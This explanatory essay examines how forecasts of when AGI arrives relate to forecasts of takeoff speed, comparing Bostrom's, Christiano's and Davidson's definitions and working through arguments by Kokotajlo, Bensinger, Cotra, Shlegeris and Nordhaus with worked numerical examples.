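# What AI timelines and takeoff speed imply about each other

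## When AI arrives and how fast it then changes the world

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated milestone, such as being able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having limited effects to transforming the world, and takeoff speed describes how long that period lasts. In principle, AI could arrive early or late, and in either case the change that follows could take a month or thirty years.

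Forecasters often use their views on AI timelines to predict takeoff speed, or the reverse. Some hold that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, a slow takeoff is unlikely, because there is no time left for one. Others expect a slow takeoff, see no sign that it has begun, and conclude that powerful AI is far off. Both arguments depend heavily on the meaning of "slow takeoff", which people in this debate define in several different ways.

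### The date

Strictly speaking, a timeline is a probability distribution over when AI will arrive. Someone with "2035 timelines" usually has a median of 2035, and may well also give substantial probability to 2029 and 2060.

Forecasts need to define the milestone as carefully as they estimate the date. Here, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do essentially all cognitive work that people do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, sets a lower bar, requiring AI to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Such differences in wording can shift forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited in the review, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which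 also requires businesses to deploy the machines, was 2116.

Sarma and colleagues also note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions, so definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. As of early 2026, they found that forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power centred on the 2030s, while some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI laboratories, expected AGI within one to four years.

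### Three clocks for takeoff

Most of the debate uses one of three definitions of takeoff speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the oldest in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed another in 2018, and Tom Davidson used a third in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, his 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

| Definition | Where it starts | Where it stops | What counts as slow |
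|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human-level machine intelligence | Superintelligence | Decades or centuries |
| Christiano | A four-year period in which world output doubles | The first one-year period in which world output doubles | The four-year doubling is complete before the one-year doubling begins |
| Davidson | AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI that could readily automate 100% of them | No cut-off; the answer is a number of years |

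Bostrom measures takeoff from when AI reaches human level to when it becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people in nearly every domain. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives his other two categories as a moderate takeoff, which lasts months or years, and a fast one, which lasts minutes to days. Bostrom treats the rate of improvement as the effort going into making the system smarter, divided by how hard the system is to improve. He expects the effort to rise when AI reaches human level, because success attracts money and people, and to rise again past a point he calls crossover, where the AI does most of the work of improving itself. He thinks the difficulty will probably fall or hold steady. He therefore expects a fast or moderate takeoff, but doesn't rule out a slow one.

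Christiano was more interested in what happens before AGI. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he took over the gradualist side of an older debate from the economist Robin Hanson, reviving some of Hanson's arguments and adding his own. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that somebody will build a slightly worse version of AGI first, because it is easier to build, and that it would change the world almost as much. If he is right, the economy should already be growing very quickly by the time AGI arrives.

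His test for this, which AI Impacts sets beside Bostrom's categories, is that world output finishes doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year doubling begins. Similarly, it should double in eight years before it doubles in two. At growth of 3% a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. The test depends only on the order of these doublings, not on any AI milestone.

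*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI can therefore progress quite gradually and still fail the test, because its output may stay small next to the rest of the economy until shortly before it dominates. Christiano's reply to the post works through a simple case in which AI substitutes perfectly for people, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 100% to 300% of human output, which raises the total from 2 to 4 times human output. Four years before that year began, AI output was only about 1% of human output. The total therefore almost doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output pushes it past a full doubling, so this case only just counts as a slow takeoff.

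If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output is half of human output, and takes the total from 1.5 to 3 times human output. Over the preceding four years, the total has risen by only about half, or about 70% if human output also grows by 3% a year. This counts as a fast takeoff, even though the curve has no jump.

Christiano thinks several features of real economies would make takeoff slower than this calculation implies. For example, people and AI complement each other, and the supply of computers and other capital grows more slowly than the supply of AI labour. Even so, he had raised his probability of a fast takeoff on this test from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with almost all of that probability on worlds close to the boundary.

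Davidson times takeoff by the tasks AI could "readily" perform, whether or not anyone has deployed it. This means that organisations would find it profitable to rearrange their work around the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run all the copies. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020. He admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary, but a single success such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. Roughly half of the world's $100 trillion annual output pays for labour, so he estimates that AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year.

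Davidson measured takeoff by tasks rather than by economic growth (for instance, the time it takes to go from 5% a year to 30%) because bottlenecks might hold output down while AI capabilities grew very rapidly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, has related objections to measuring takeoff by output. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the same framework, distinguishes *capabilities takeoff*, how quickly AI improves around human level, from *impact takeoff*, how quickly its effect on the world grows. Davidson's measure mostly tracks capabilities, and Christiano's test tracks impact. The more slowly firms adopt AI, the more the two will differ.

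The most important mismatch is that Davidson's measure of takeoff ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. Davidson's median for the time from 20% to 100% is three years, and his best guess for the time from AGI to superintelligence is less than a year. The same forecast therefore gives a takeoff of three years by Davidson's measure and some months by Bostrom's. A "three-year takeoff" is hard to interpret unless the forecaster says which measure they mean.

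Even people who measure takeoff over similar periods can label its speed differently. Cotton-Barratt and Ord measure from near-human AI to AI that far exceeds humans in almost all areas, which is roughly the same period Bostrom uses. But they call a takeoff fast if it takes days, weeks or months, and slow if it takes years or decades. Bostrom would call both a six-month and a five-year transition "moderate", while they would call the first "fast" and the second "slow". Barnett (2020) complained in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* that when he asked people what they meant by slow or fast takeoff, they often said something quite different from what he had assumed.

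### Length and shape

How long a takeoff lasts is separate from whether it is smooth or comes in jumps. Suppose someone in 2000 expects AI to remain modest for decades and then, around 2029, to go from the first transformative systems to superintelligence in a single year, simply because developers keep training bigger models. This person expects a long timeline and a fast takeoff, but the takeoff is still gradual because each model is only somewhat better than the last.

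For example, suppose a transformative system takes 3 × 10^33 arithmetic operations to train and superintelligence takes 10^34. A developer whose training runs triple in size every year would cross that gap, a factor of a little over three, in about a year. The opposite combination, a takeoff that happens in sudden jumps but lasts decades, is also possible. AI might jump to human level, stay there for thirty years while researchers look for a missing idea, and then jump again.

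Christiano's test mixes the two properties. A jump straight from 3% growth to 100% fails it, but so does a perfectly smooth acceleration that happens too quickly, as in the case where AI output quadruples. This report therefore uses *gradual* and *sudden* only for the shape of progress. Unless stated otherwise, *slow takeoff* means a takeoff that passes Christiano's test, and *fast takeoff* means one that fails it.

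### Why "slow" sounds like "late"

The word "fast" also causes confusion. Takeoff speed describes how quickly AI changes the world once takeoff begins, but newcomers hear "fast takeoff" as a claim that AI will arrive soon. A fast takeoff can still come late, just as a fast flight to New York can land after a slower one that left earlier.

Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, made this complaint at length in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024), having long misunderstood the term in roughly this way. The confusion arose partly because Christiano, who popularised the phrase, happened to expect both a smoother takeoff and a later arrival than many of the people he was arguing with. The post's title reflects a suspicion that a smooth takeoff would, if anything, reach its end sooner. Raemon worried that policymakers might hear "slow takeoff"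 and conclude that they had decades to prepare.

Raemon proposed replacing the terms with "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". "Continuous" and "discontinuous" would also work, but Raemon doubted that people would accept so many syllables. These words don't suggest when takeoff will begin, but they also don't indicate how long it will last, which is often what people want to know. A smooth takeoff that lasts one year would feel abrupt to nearly everyone living through it. "Long" and "short" takeoff would indicate duration, but they sound too much like long and short timelines. One suggestion in the discussion of the post was to use two words instead of one, the first for how rapid the takeoff is and the second for how soon it begins.

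### Four combinations

Crossing the two questions gives four positions. In the table, "near" means within a few years of writing and "far" means later than that. Two entries fit imperfectly. Davidson belongs under "fast" only if three years counts as fast, and a takeoff that is short by his measure could still pass Christiano's test. The combination of near and slow appears more often as a hope than as a forecast. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes the strongest case it can for preferring that combination, a view it associates with people at OpenAI.

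| Arrival | Takeoff | Holder | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Slow | *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* | Might be the safest path (a preference, with no prediction that it will happen) |
| Near | Fast | Kokotajlo | Superintelligence is a few years away, and takeoff will be fast on Christiano's test |
| Far | Slow | Christiano | Transformative AI is most likely in the 2030s rather than the 2020s; a 50–60% chance of slow takeoff |
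| Far | Fast | Davidson | His model's median year for AGI is 2043; his own median for going from 20% to 100% of tasks is three years |

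## The argument from short timelines to a fast takeoff

Few forecasters expect AGI to be near and takeoff to be slow, because the two barely fit on the calendar together. The argument goes like this:

1. A slow takeoff lasts several years, and people can see it happening because output grows much faster than usual.
2. No such takeoff has begun.
3. AGI will arrive within a few years.
4. Therefore, takeoff will not be slow.

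It relies on a very simple identity:

end of takeoff = start of takeoff + duration

If takeoff hasn't started, it can't last longer than the time between today and its end. Someone who, in October 2026, expects takeoff to be over by the end of 2029 must therefore expect it to last at most a little more than three years, which rules out a four-year takeoff.

To use the identity, we need a date for the end of takeoff, but a short timeline only gives a date for AGI. So the argument also depends on takeoff ending soon after AGI arrives, either because output doubles within a year or because superintelligence makes the ordinary economy irrelevant. Most people who make the argument already believe this and rarely say so. People also dispute whether takeoff has already begun, but we will assume for now that it hasn't.

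### Working the calendar

Christiano's four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year. If growth jumps from 3% to that rate on 1 January 2027, output finishes doubling at the end of 2030. The first one-year doubling then can't begin until 1 January 2031 or finish until 1 January 2032.

These dates assume that the one-year doubling has to *start* after the four-year one ends. On a looser reading of Christiano's sentence, it only has to *end* afterwards, so the two periods could overlap and the one-year doubling could run from January 2030 to January 2031, a year earlier. *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, uses the looser wording. Its 45 forecasters had put the chance at 61%.

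But the looser reading makes the test far too easy to pass. Suppose output grows by 3% a year for three years, from 100 to about 109, and then leaps to about 219 in the fourth. This is the kind of abrupt change Christiano wanted to exclude. Yet output passes 200, completing a four-year doubling, about seven weeks before it completes the one-year doubling. The same happens with any sudden one-year doubling unless output was shrinking beforehand, so only the strict reading separates slow takeoffs from fast ones.

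Even on the strict reading, 2031 isn't a hard limit, because the four years in which output doubles can include years of ordinary growth that have already passed. The table assumes growth of 3% a year up to the end of 2026 and a constant higher rate after that.

| Four-year doubling | Ordinary years it includes | Growth needed in each remaining year | Earliest one-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
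| 2024–2027 | 3 | 83% | 2028 |
| 2025–2028 | 2 | 37% | 2029 |
| 2026–2029 | 1 | 25% | 2030 |
| 2027–2030 | 0 | 19% | 2031 |

Someone who expects world output to double during 2029 can still expect a slow takeoff, as long as they also expect output to grow by 37% in both 2027 and 2028. That is about twelve times the usual rate, and that growth would have to begin in less than three months.

Christiano's companion condition, that output doubles in eight years before it doubles in two, makes these compressed schedules even harder to achieve. If a one-year doubling follows immediately, every row of the table fails this condition because the first two-year doubling begins before the eight-year doubling is complete. The overlap is about six months in the bottom row and about twenty months in the top row. A takeoff that meets both conditions would usually need a longer build-up than the table allows.

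The premise that a slow takeoff takes several years therefore holds on any plausible path for the economy, but it isn't true by definition. In a narrow range of cases, a takeoff could count as slow under the test and still take only a year or two from now.

### Kokotajlo's statement of the tension

Kokotajlo described the tension in 2021, in comments on a debate between Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects a very fast takeoff. He assumed everyone agreed that if fewer than ten years remained, takeoff probably wouldn't be the gradual, widely distributed, multi-year process that Christiano described. Christiano largely accepted this in his reply.

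Kokotajlo's example was human-level AGI in 2030. He argued that, on Christiano's view, the world economy should then double from 2025 through 2028 and again in 2029. It should probably also have been accelerating already in 2021, but he saw no sign that it was.

The first of those four years is over, and the second nearly is. If output grew by about 3% in each of them, the doubling he described needs growth of 37% a year over the remaining two, as in the second row of the table. Spread evenly over all four years, the doubling would have needed 19% a year.

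Kokotajlo had another reason, which doesn't depend on how long output takes to double. While the AI industry is young, a developer can quickly make its models many times larger, because it is spending very little compared with what it could spend. Christiano expects competition to use up easy gains like this before AI becomes extremely powerful. Kokotajlo thought ten years was too short for the industry to mature that far. He argued that if the ideas of 2021 could have produced something extremely powerful with less than ten million times more computing power, then the industry wasn't an efficient market, because investors were passing up an enormous opportunity. In that case, AGI could arrive while developers still had room to scale up abruptly.

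He also doubted that world output was the right thing to watch. He cared more about the point of no return, after which people can do little to reduce the danger from AI, and he expected it to come before economic growth picked up. If he is right, Christiano's test could classify a takeoff correctly without identifying when that point was reached.

Short timelines and ordinary growth are much stronger evidence against a slow takeoff with large economic effects than against a long, gradual build-up in what AI can do. Suppose AI improves steadily for six years while firms make little use of it. Output would stay close to its old path, then leap once AI systems became capable enough to be useful without firms slowly reorganising around them. Takeoff would be fast on Christiano's test, even though the technology had improved gradually throughout.

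### What a four-year doubling requires

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came at the question from the other side in the same discussion. He listed what would have to happen for output to double in four years before it doubled in one. The list was his reconstruction of Yudkowsky's thinking, and he warned that he had probably got some of the details wrong. In slightly condensed form, it runs:

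- World output must at some point double within a year, and must double within four years before that.
- It must be possible to build AI capable of driving the four-year doubling before anyone builds superintelligence.
- This AI must not speed up research so much that superintelligence follows in under four years.
- Superintelligence must not be so close already that developers reach it within four years anyway.
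- Researchers must choose to develop this kind of AI in time, which may take foresight and risky bets.
- People must find a wide variety of large economic uses for it, and exploit them, before superintelligence arrives.
- Regulators must let them.

He added, more tentatively, that the first groups to build such AI would have to care about transforming the economy. They might prefer to do basic research or prepare for AGI. Because a slow takeoff would have to meet so many conditions, he thought Yudkowsky would give it a probability far below 30%.

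Of the items on the list, short timelines bear most directly on how close superintelligence already is. If it is three years away, a four-year doubling that starts now can't finish first, whatever researchers, businesses and regulators do. Short timelines also leave people less time to find uses for AI and reorganise work around it. But the rest of the list would be nearly as demanding if AGI were fifty years off, so most of Bensinger's reasons to expect a fast takeoff don't depend on short timelines.

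Long lists of conditions can make almost anything look unlikely. Six independent conditions with an 80% chance each will all hold only 26% of the time. But the conditions here aren't independent. If AI improves gradually enough for firms to profit from early versions, investors have a reason to fund those versions and researchers to build them. In the extreme case, where the conditions all hold or all fail together, the chance that they all hold is 80%.

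Bensinger anticipated this objection. He accepted that several conditions could be met at once if civilisation is fairly competent, or if AI systems come in a smooth range of abilities. He thought Yudkowsky would regard such assumptions as somewhere between unsupported and plainly contradicted by experience. He also pointed out that the world could be more competent, and AI progress smoother, than Yudkowsky believes and still not produce a complete four-year doubling, which is quite a narrow target. This last point seems right, and it is partly a criticism of the test. In Christiano's own simple model, the boundary between slow and fast takeoff is where AI output roughly triples every year, so slightly faster growth turns a slow takeoff into a fast one.

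A failed condition does not always lead to a fast takeoff, either. If regulation or a physical bottleneck stops world output from ever doubling within a year, there may be no takeoff at all. Another participant in the discussion guessed that Yudkowsky would give 5% to a soft takeoff, 80% to a hard one, and 15% to "something else".

### Which belief gives way

Kokotajlo resolved this tension by giving up slow takeoff, because he found the arguments about timelines more solid than the arguments about takeoff speed. He thought Christiano mostly did the opposite and lowered his probability of AGI within ten years, as did Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster whose timelines model estimates how much computing power AGI would take. He added that each side did a bit of both.

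"If AGI is near, takeoff will not be slow" and "if takeoff will be slow, AGI is not near" are contrapositives, so each is true exactly when the other is. Both rule out only one of the four combinations, that AGI is near and takeoff is slow. Both also assume that takeoff hasn't started, and fail if it has.

The symmetry survives when people hold the beliefs with less than certainty. By the ordinary rules of conditional probability,

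P(slow | near) / P(slow) = P(near | slow) / P(near)

since both sides equal P(near and slow) / [P(near) × P(slow)]. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to near AGI, a 60% chance to a slow takeoff, and a 4% chance to both together. If they become convinced that AGI is near, their probability of a slow takeoff falls from 60% to 20%. If they instead become convinced that takeoff will be slow, their probability of near AGI falls from 20% to about 7%. In each case the belief drops to a third of what it was.

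So Kokotajlo and Christiano could agree completely about how unlikely it is that AGI is near and takeoff will be slow, and still draw opposite conclusions. Which of them is right depends on whether the evidence for near AGI is better than the evidence for a slow takeoff. Someone with no view on either would learn from the argument only that they shouldn't believe both.

Forecasters who lean towards a slow takeoff can avoid the tension by expecting AI to arrive later. In April 2025 the Metaculus community gave a 57% forecast on *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018), which uses Christiano's exact wording. On a separate question, Metaculus' median date for the arrival of transformative AI was December 2040, which leaves ample time for a four-year doubling first. But the range around that median began in October 2030, and a slow takeoff would be hard to fit in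 before then.

### When the clock starts at AGI

The argument so far depends on AGI coming near the end of takeoff. On Bostrom's definition, AGI comes at the beginning, so the argument fails. If AGI arrives in 2028, takeoff starts in 2028, and the identity doesn't constrain how long takeoff lasts. Superintelligence might follow in 2029, which Bostrom would call a moderate takeoff, or in 2068, which he would call a slow one.

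A short AGI timeline limits the length of takeoff only if the forecaster also expects superintelligence soon. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2035, and thinks that AGI hasn't arrived yet, can rule out a takeoff that lasts decades but not one that lasts five years.

Davidson's measure also puts AGI roughly at the end of takeoff, but the takeoff is usually shorter. In his Open Philanthropy report, he gives a median of three years for AI to go from 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, with a 10% chance that it takes less than about four months and a 20% chance that it takes more than ten years. If AGI is three years away and AI has not yet reached the 20% mark, takeoff must take less than three years, which rules out the slower half of his distribution. If all start dates were otherwise equally likely, the median of what remains is about one year.

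Someone with Davidson's views therefore wouldn't be surprised if AGI were three years away. They would expect a shorter takeoff than before, but they wouldn't have to abandon any category of takeoff. The argument from short timelines is strongest on Christiano's test, because its threshold is four years and short timelines can be shorter than that.

### Near AGI and a long transition

Some people say that AGI is near but that the world will change slowly after it arrives. Cotra discusses them in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post from early 2026 on her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. A decade ago, she writes, debates about the danger of AI were often about whether AGI was twenty years away or more than a century. Now even relative sceptics about the danger often expect AGI within ten years or five, or think it arrived two months ago. She suspects that many of them expect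 AGI very soon but think AI will not transform the real world for a very long time.

She illustrates the difference by fixing a date and varying what comes after it. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress, at the average pace of the past twenty years, those fields will make in each calendar year.

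On the fast view, AI that fully automates AI research improves itself into something vastly superhuman within months. Physical technology hardly changes during that time, but then makes advances in months, weeks or even days that would have taken people centuries.

On what Cotra calls the slow view, AI also improves AI in an accelerating loop, but the loop starts only once machines can do the physical work too, including making the chips and building the equipment that AI needs. Physical technology speeds up more gradually, starting before AI can fully replace scientists. Even so, the world becomes unrecognisable within years.

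She suspects that most sceptics expect neither. They think automated science might speed up research modestly, or only stop it from slowing down. Some expect AGI to keep growth in the leading economies at 2% a year for a while longer, or to raise it by half a percentage point. At 2.5% a year, output takes 28 years to double. This isn't a slow takeoff on Christiano's test, because output never comes close to doubling in four years.

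Cotra thinks this disagreement explains much of the argument over policy. A six-month lead in AI might let a country impose its will on everyone else if six months were enough to gain centuries of weapons technology, but the lead would matter much less if AI only added half a percentage point to growth.

These sceptics reject the unstated assumption in the argument from short timelines that AGI comes close to the end of takeoff, so they aren't a counterexample to it. Often they can reject it because they mean something weaker by "AGI". Cotra notes that people with timelines of only a year or two are more likely than others to have a milder milestone in mind. The takeoff they expect then looks longer because they start counting from a less capable system.

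The term "AGI" can be used broadly enough to cover systems that already exist. In January 2026 Planned Obsolescence disputed a claim by Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition of it, which is highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Cotra and others disagreed that the model qualified. But anyone who agrees with Ball has to accept that AGI can arrive without an immediate one-year doubling of world output, since no such doubling followed. For them, a short timeline to AGI is no reason to expect a fast takeoff by Christiano's test.

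A date for "AGI" is thus a poor guide to whether someone's views on timelines and takeoff speed conflict. The dates by which they expect superintelligence, or world output doubling within a year, are more useful. A sceptic who expects "AGI" next year and superintelligence in 2070, if ever, has long timelines for the events that end a takeoff, which leaves decades for a slow one.

Cotra holds the date fixed at 2028 only to make the views easier to compare. She says that in reality, someone who expects a slower takeoff will probably also expect automated science to arrive later, with more acceleration beforehand. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a research note from January 2026, similarly predicts that if developers take until 2045 to fully automate AI research, progress afterward will probably be slower than if they had managed it sooner.

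The takeoff in question begins only once AI research is automated, so a shortage of time beforehand can't explain why an early date would make it faster. Something about arriving early has to speed up what comes next. One candidate, from Kokotajlo, is that the industry would still be young, so developers could still multiply the size of their models very quickly.

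## The argument from a slow takeoff to long timelines

Someone who expects a slow takeoff, and thinks it hasn't started, can rule out AGI in the next three or four years because the takeoff would take at least that long. But people who reason this way often predict much later dates, such as 2045 or 2100. For that, they need a reason to think takeoff won't start for a long time. They might point to what AI can't yet do, what investors haven't funded, or how hard each step of progress is.

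### Missing precursors

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues that if takeoff is slow, AI should become useful in many ways before it becomes AGI. Someone who expects a slow takeoff can therefore say that AGI isn't close because AI can't yet do X, where X might be earning a trillion dollars a year or being as competent as a bee. This reasoning doesn't work if takeoff is fast, because AI might then go from well below X to AGI with little in between.

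Shlegeris concludes that arguments for a fast takeoff should, on balance, shift people towards shorter timelines, even though he accepts that a slow takeoff would also speed up AI development. He thinks this is why, among the people he knows who think a lot about AI safety, those who believe in a slow takeoff also tend to believe in long timelines.

He illustrates the argument with a graph of AI capability over time. One curve climbs gradually, while the other stays low for longer and then shoots up. A horizontal green line marks what AI can do now. The gradual curve crosses this line early in its climb, with most of the distance still to go. The sudden curve crosses it much closer to the end.

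Suppose AGI would earn $50 trillion a year, roughly the world's wage bill, and AI now earns $100 billion. If revenue doubles every year, AGI is nine years away. If it triples every year, AGI is a little under six years away. But if revenue can jump at the end, AI could earn $100 billion this year and AGI could arrive next year.

The graph may make the sudden curve look more informative than it is. If the curve is nearly flat before it rises, AI's present level is compatible with AGI in one year or in thirty. The absence of X gives believers in slow takeoff a reason to rule out early dates. It doesn't give believers in fast takeoff a reason to expect early dates, and their timelines are shorter on average only because they can't rule those dates out.

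We know roughly how capable AI is and how quickly it is improving, but not how capable it must become before growth explodes. Given what AI can do today, expecting a slow takeoff means placing that threshold higher.

How much later AGI must be depends on the choice of X. X has to come before AGI on any gradual path, and getting from X to AGI has to take a long time. In the example above, if revenue doubles annually, AGI is still between five and six years away when revenue reaches a trillion dollars a year. The fact that revenue hasn't reached that level therefore rules out AGI within about six years, but it is much weaker evidence about 2045. The time from a bee to AGI is even harder to estimate.

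Forecasters have also been wrong about how long AI's limits would last. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* gives the example of Frey and Osborne, who predicted in 2013 that computerisation would depend on programmers' ability to plan explicitly for every contingency. Later developments overturned that prediction, and the rise of generative AI then helped to overturn a newer one. This is a problem for anyone who turns "AI can't do X" into a date decades away, because they also have to assume that the limit will last a long time. It doesn't refute Shlegeris, who only needs AI to lack X today.

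### What investors would have noticed

A related argument is based on investors' behavior rather than on AI itself. If progress is gradual and AGI needs only a little more computing power than developers already use, slightly weaker systems should already be extremely profitable, and firms should have rushed to build bigger ones. If they haven't, AGI probably needs far more computing power, which will take longer to become affordable.

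Kokotajlo used the same reasoning in the opposite direction and concluded that the market was inefficient. Someone who trusts the market more than he does should lower their probability that AGI is within reach.

Cotra's timelines model, a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", can illustrate how the argument affects a forecast. It uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, and then estimates when a developer could afford that much. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, Cotra divided 90% of her probability among several such comparisons and kept the other 10% for the possibility that all the resulting estimates were much too low.

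The lowest anchor is the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. At 10^15 operations per second, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in thirty years. That is only about three times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its largest language model in 2020. If this were enough, AGI would have been affordable almost immediately. The chance of early AGI therefore depends heavily on how much weight the lowest requirements get, and the argument from investment makes those requirements less plausible.

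For example, suppose a forecaster in 2020 gives a 20% chance that AGI needs only a little more computing power and an 80% chance that it needs a lot more. They then observe that investors aren't rushing to build bigger systems. (These numbers are illustrative and aren't Cotra's.)

| How the forecaster expects AI's value to grow | Chance of no rush if AGI needs little more | Chance of no rush if it needs much more | Resulting probability that it needs little more |
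|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually, with alert investors | 20% | 90% | 5% |
| In a jump near the end | 80% | 90% | 18% |

The observation is the same in both rows, but it cuts the probability by three-quarters for someone who expects gradual progress and hardly changes it for someone who expects a jump. It would also hardly change the probability for someone who expects gradual progress but thinks investors are slow to notice it.

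Even a large adjustment of this kind can matter less than the other parts of the model. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, while the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, a 30% annual gain cuts the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 4, and a 200% gain cuts it by about 240. Requirements that seemed far out of reach in 2020 could therefore be met much sooner than her model implied.

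Cotra's own forecast has moved in that direction. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, a report from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), says she originally estimated about a 50% chance by 2050 and 80% by 2100. By 2022 she had moved her median up to about 2040.

Investors have changed their behaviour too. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $155 billion on capital projects in 2022. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, a 2026 working paper by Wachter and Wachter, puts the 2025 figure for the five largest US technology firms at $380 billion, with forecasts of about twice that for 2026. It estimates that the planned spending makes sense if firms think a boom could multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. This doesn't show that the firms expect AGI, but forecasters can no longer argue that AGI must be distant because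 nobody is rushing to scale up.

### A shared cause

Slow takeoff and long timelines might also go together because they have the same cause. If every improvement in AI is hard, progress will be gradual and AGI will take a long time. If AI needs only modest abilities to set off explosive growth, takeoff could be sudden and come soon, before firms have found many uses for AI.

A simple model makes the connection clearer. Let each doubling of AI's usefulness take *d* years, let AGI be *k* doublings away, and let takeoff cover the last *m* of them. Then:

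time until AGI = *k* × *d*

length of takeoff = *m* × *d*

If *k* = 10, *m* = 4 and each doubling takes a year, AGI is ten years away and takeoff lasts four years. If each doubling takes three years, AGI is thirty years away and takeoff lasts twelve. When progress is harder, the timeline and the takeoff lengthen by the same factor. But if explosive growth is only two doublings away, AI will be just four times as useful as it is today when that growth begins, and may barely have changed the economy.

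Unlike the arguments from missing precursors and investment, this one doesn't depend on observing that takeoff hasn't started. But it supports only a correlation between slow takeoff and long timelines. Suppose there is an even chance that progress is hard or easy. If it is hard, there is an 80% chance of a slow takeoff and, independently, an 80% chance that AGI is more than fifteen years away. If it is easy, both chances are 20%. Learning that takeoff will be slow then raises the probability that AGI is more than fifteen years away from 50% to 68%.

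If the forecaster already knows that progress is hard, they should start at 80%, and learning that takeoff will be slow should not change their estimate. It is easy to count the same evidence twice here. Someone might expect AGI to take decades because research is difficult, expect a slow takeoff for the same reason, and then treat the slow takeoff as further evidence that AGI is distant.

The model also assumes that the difficulty is spread fairly evenly. If AGI depends on a single missing idea, researchers might take fifty years to find it and then make very rapid progress, so AGI could be hard to reach and still arrive suddenly.

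### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked in American economic data for the precursors that would be expected if computers were about to cause explosive growth. The tests below come from his 2017 revision, and he published the paper in a journal in 2021.

In his model, firms produce output with labour and "information capital", such as computers and software, which improves rapidly. The crucial quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another as their relative costs change. If it is below one, labour remains a bottleneck, and better computers eventually stop mattering much for growth. If it is above one, capital's share of income approaches 100%, and output becomes nearly proportional to capital:

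Y = cAK

Here Y is output, K is the amount of capital, A is its quality and c is a constant. If quality improves at rate h and people save a fraction s of output, then, ignoring depreciation, output grows at the rate

h + sY/K

But Y/K equals cA, which is itself growing at rate h. The growth rate therefore rises without limit.

In a simulation by Nordhaus where quality improves by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25, growth rises beyond the range of his chart after about seventy years. He dates the Singularity to when growth passes 20% a year, which is almost exactly the rate that Christiano's four-year doubling requires. In the simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share of income passes 80%.

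| What the model predicts | What Nordhaus found | Result | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between labour and capital above one | About one | Ambiguous | None |
| Faster productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s; about 1% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative | None |
| A rising share of income for capital | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
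| Capital rising faster than output | A slow fall in capital relative to output since 1960 | Negative | None |
| Information capital becoming a larger share of all capital | A slow rise | Positive | More than 100 years away |
| Hidden productivity gains outside the technology industries | No broad acceleration | Negative | None |

Three tests are negative, one is ambiguous and two are weakly positive. Both positive results imply dates around the end of the century or later. The 2015 version had a somewhat different set of seven tests, of which five were negative and two were positive, with similar dates. One of the negative tests was whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the goods whose production was improving fastest. They were shifting slightly the other way, which reduced consumption growth by about 0.1% a year.

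Nordhaus assumes a slow takeoff rather than arguing for one. In his model, information capital spreads through the economy over decades, so signs of the takeoff must appear in the statistics beforehand. If his equations are run forward from 20% growth, output first doubles within a single year after roughly another two decades, which easily passes Christiano's test. He also expects clear warning signs before capital receives nearly all income, with enough time for people to think about what kind of society they want.

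Even for someone who shares that assumption, some tests are more informative than others. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), a monthly set of indicators based partly on this work, leaves out the test of capital relative to output. That ratio might rise as firms build up capital for automation, but should eventually fall as each unit of capital produces more. The lab also leaves out the elasticity because it is hard to measure consistently. Without those two tests, Nordhaus's case rests mainly on weak productivity growth and the slow rise of the two shares. In July 2026, the lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation.

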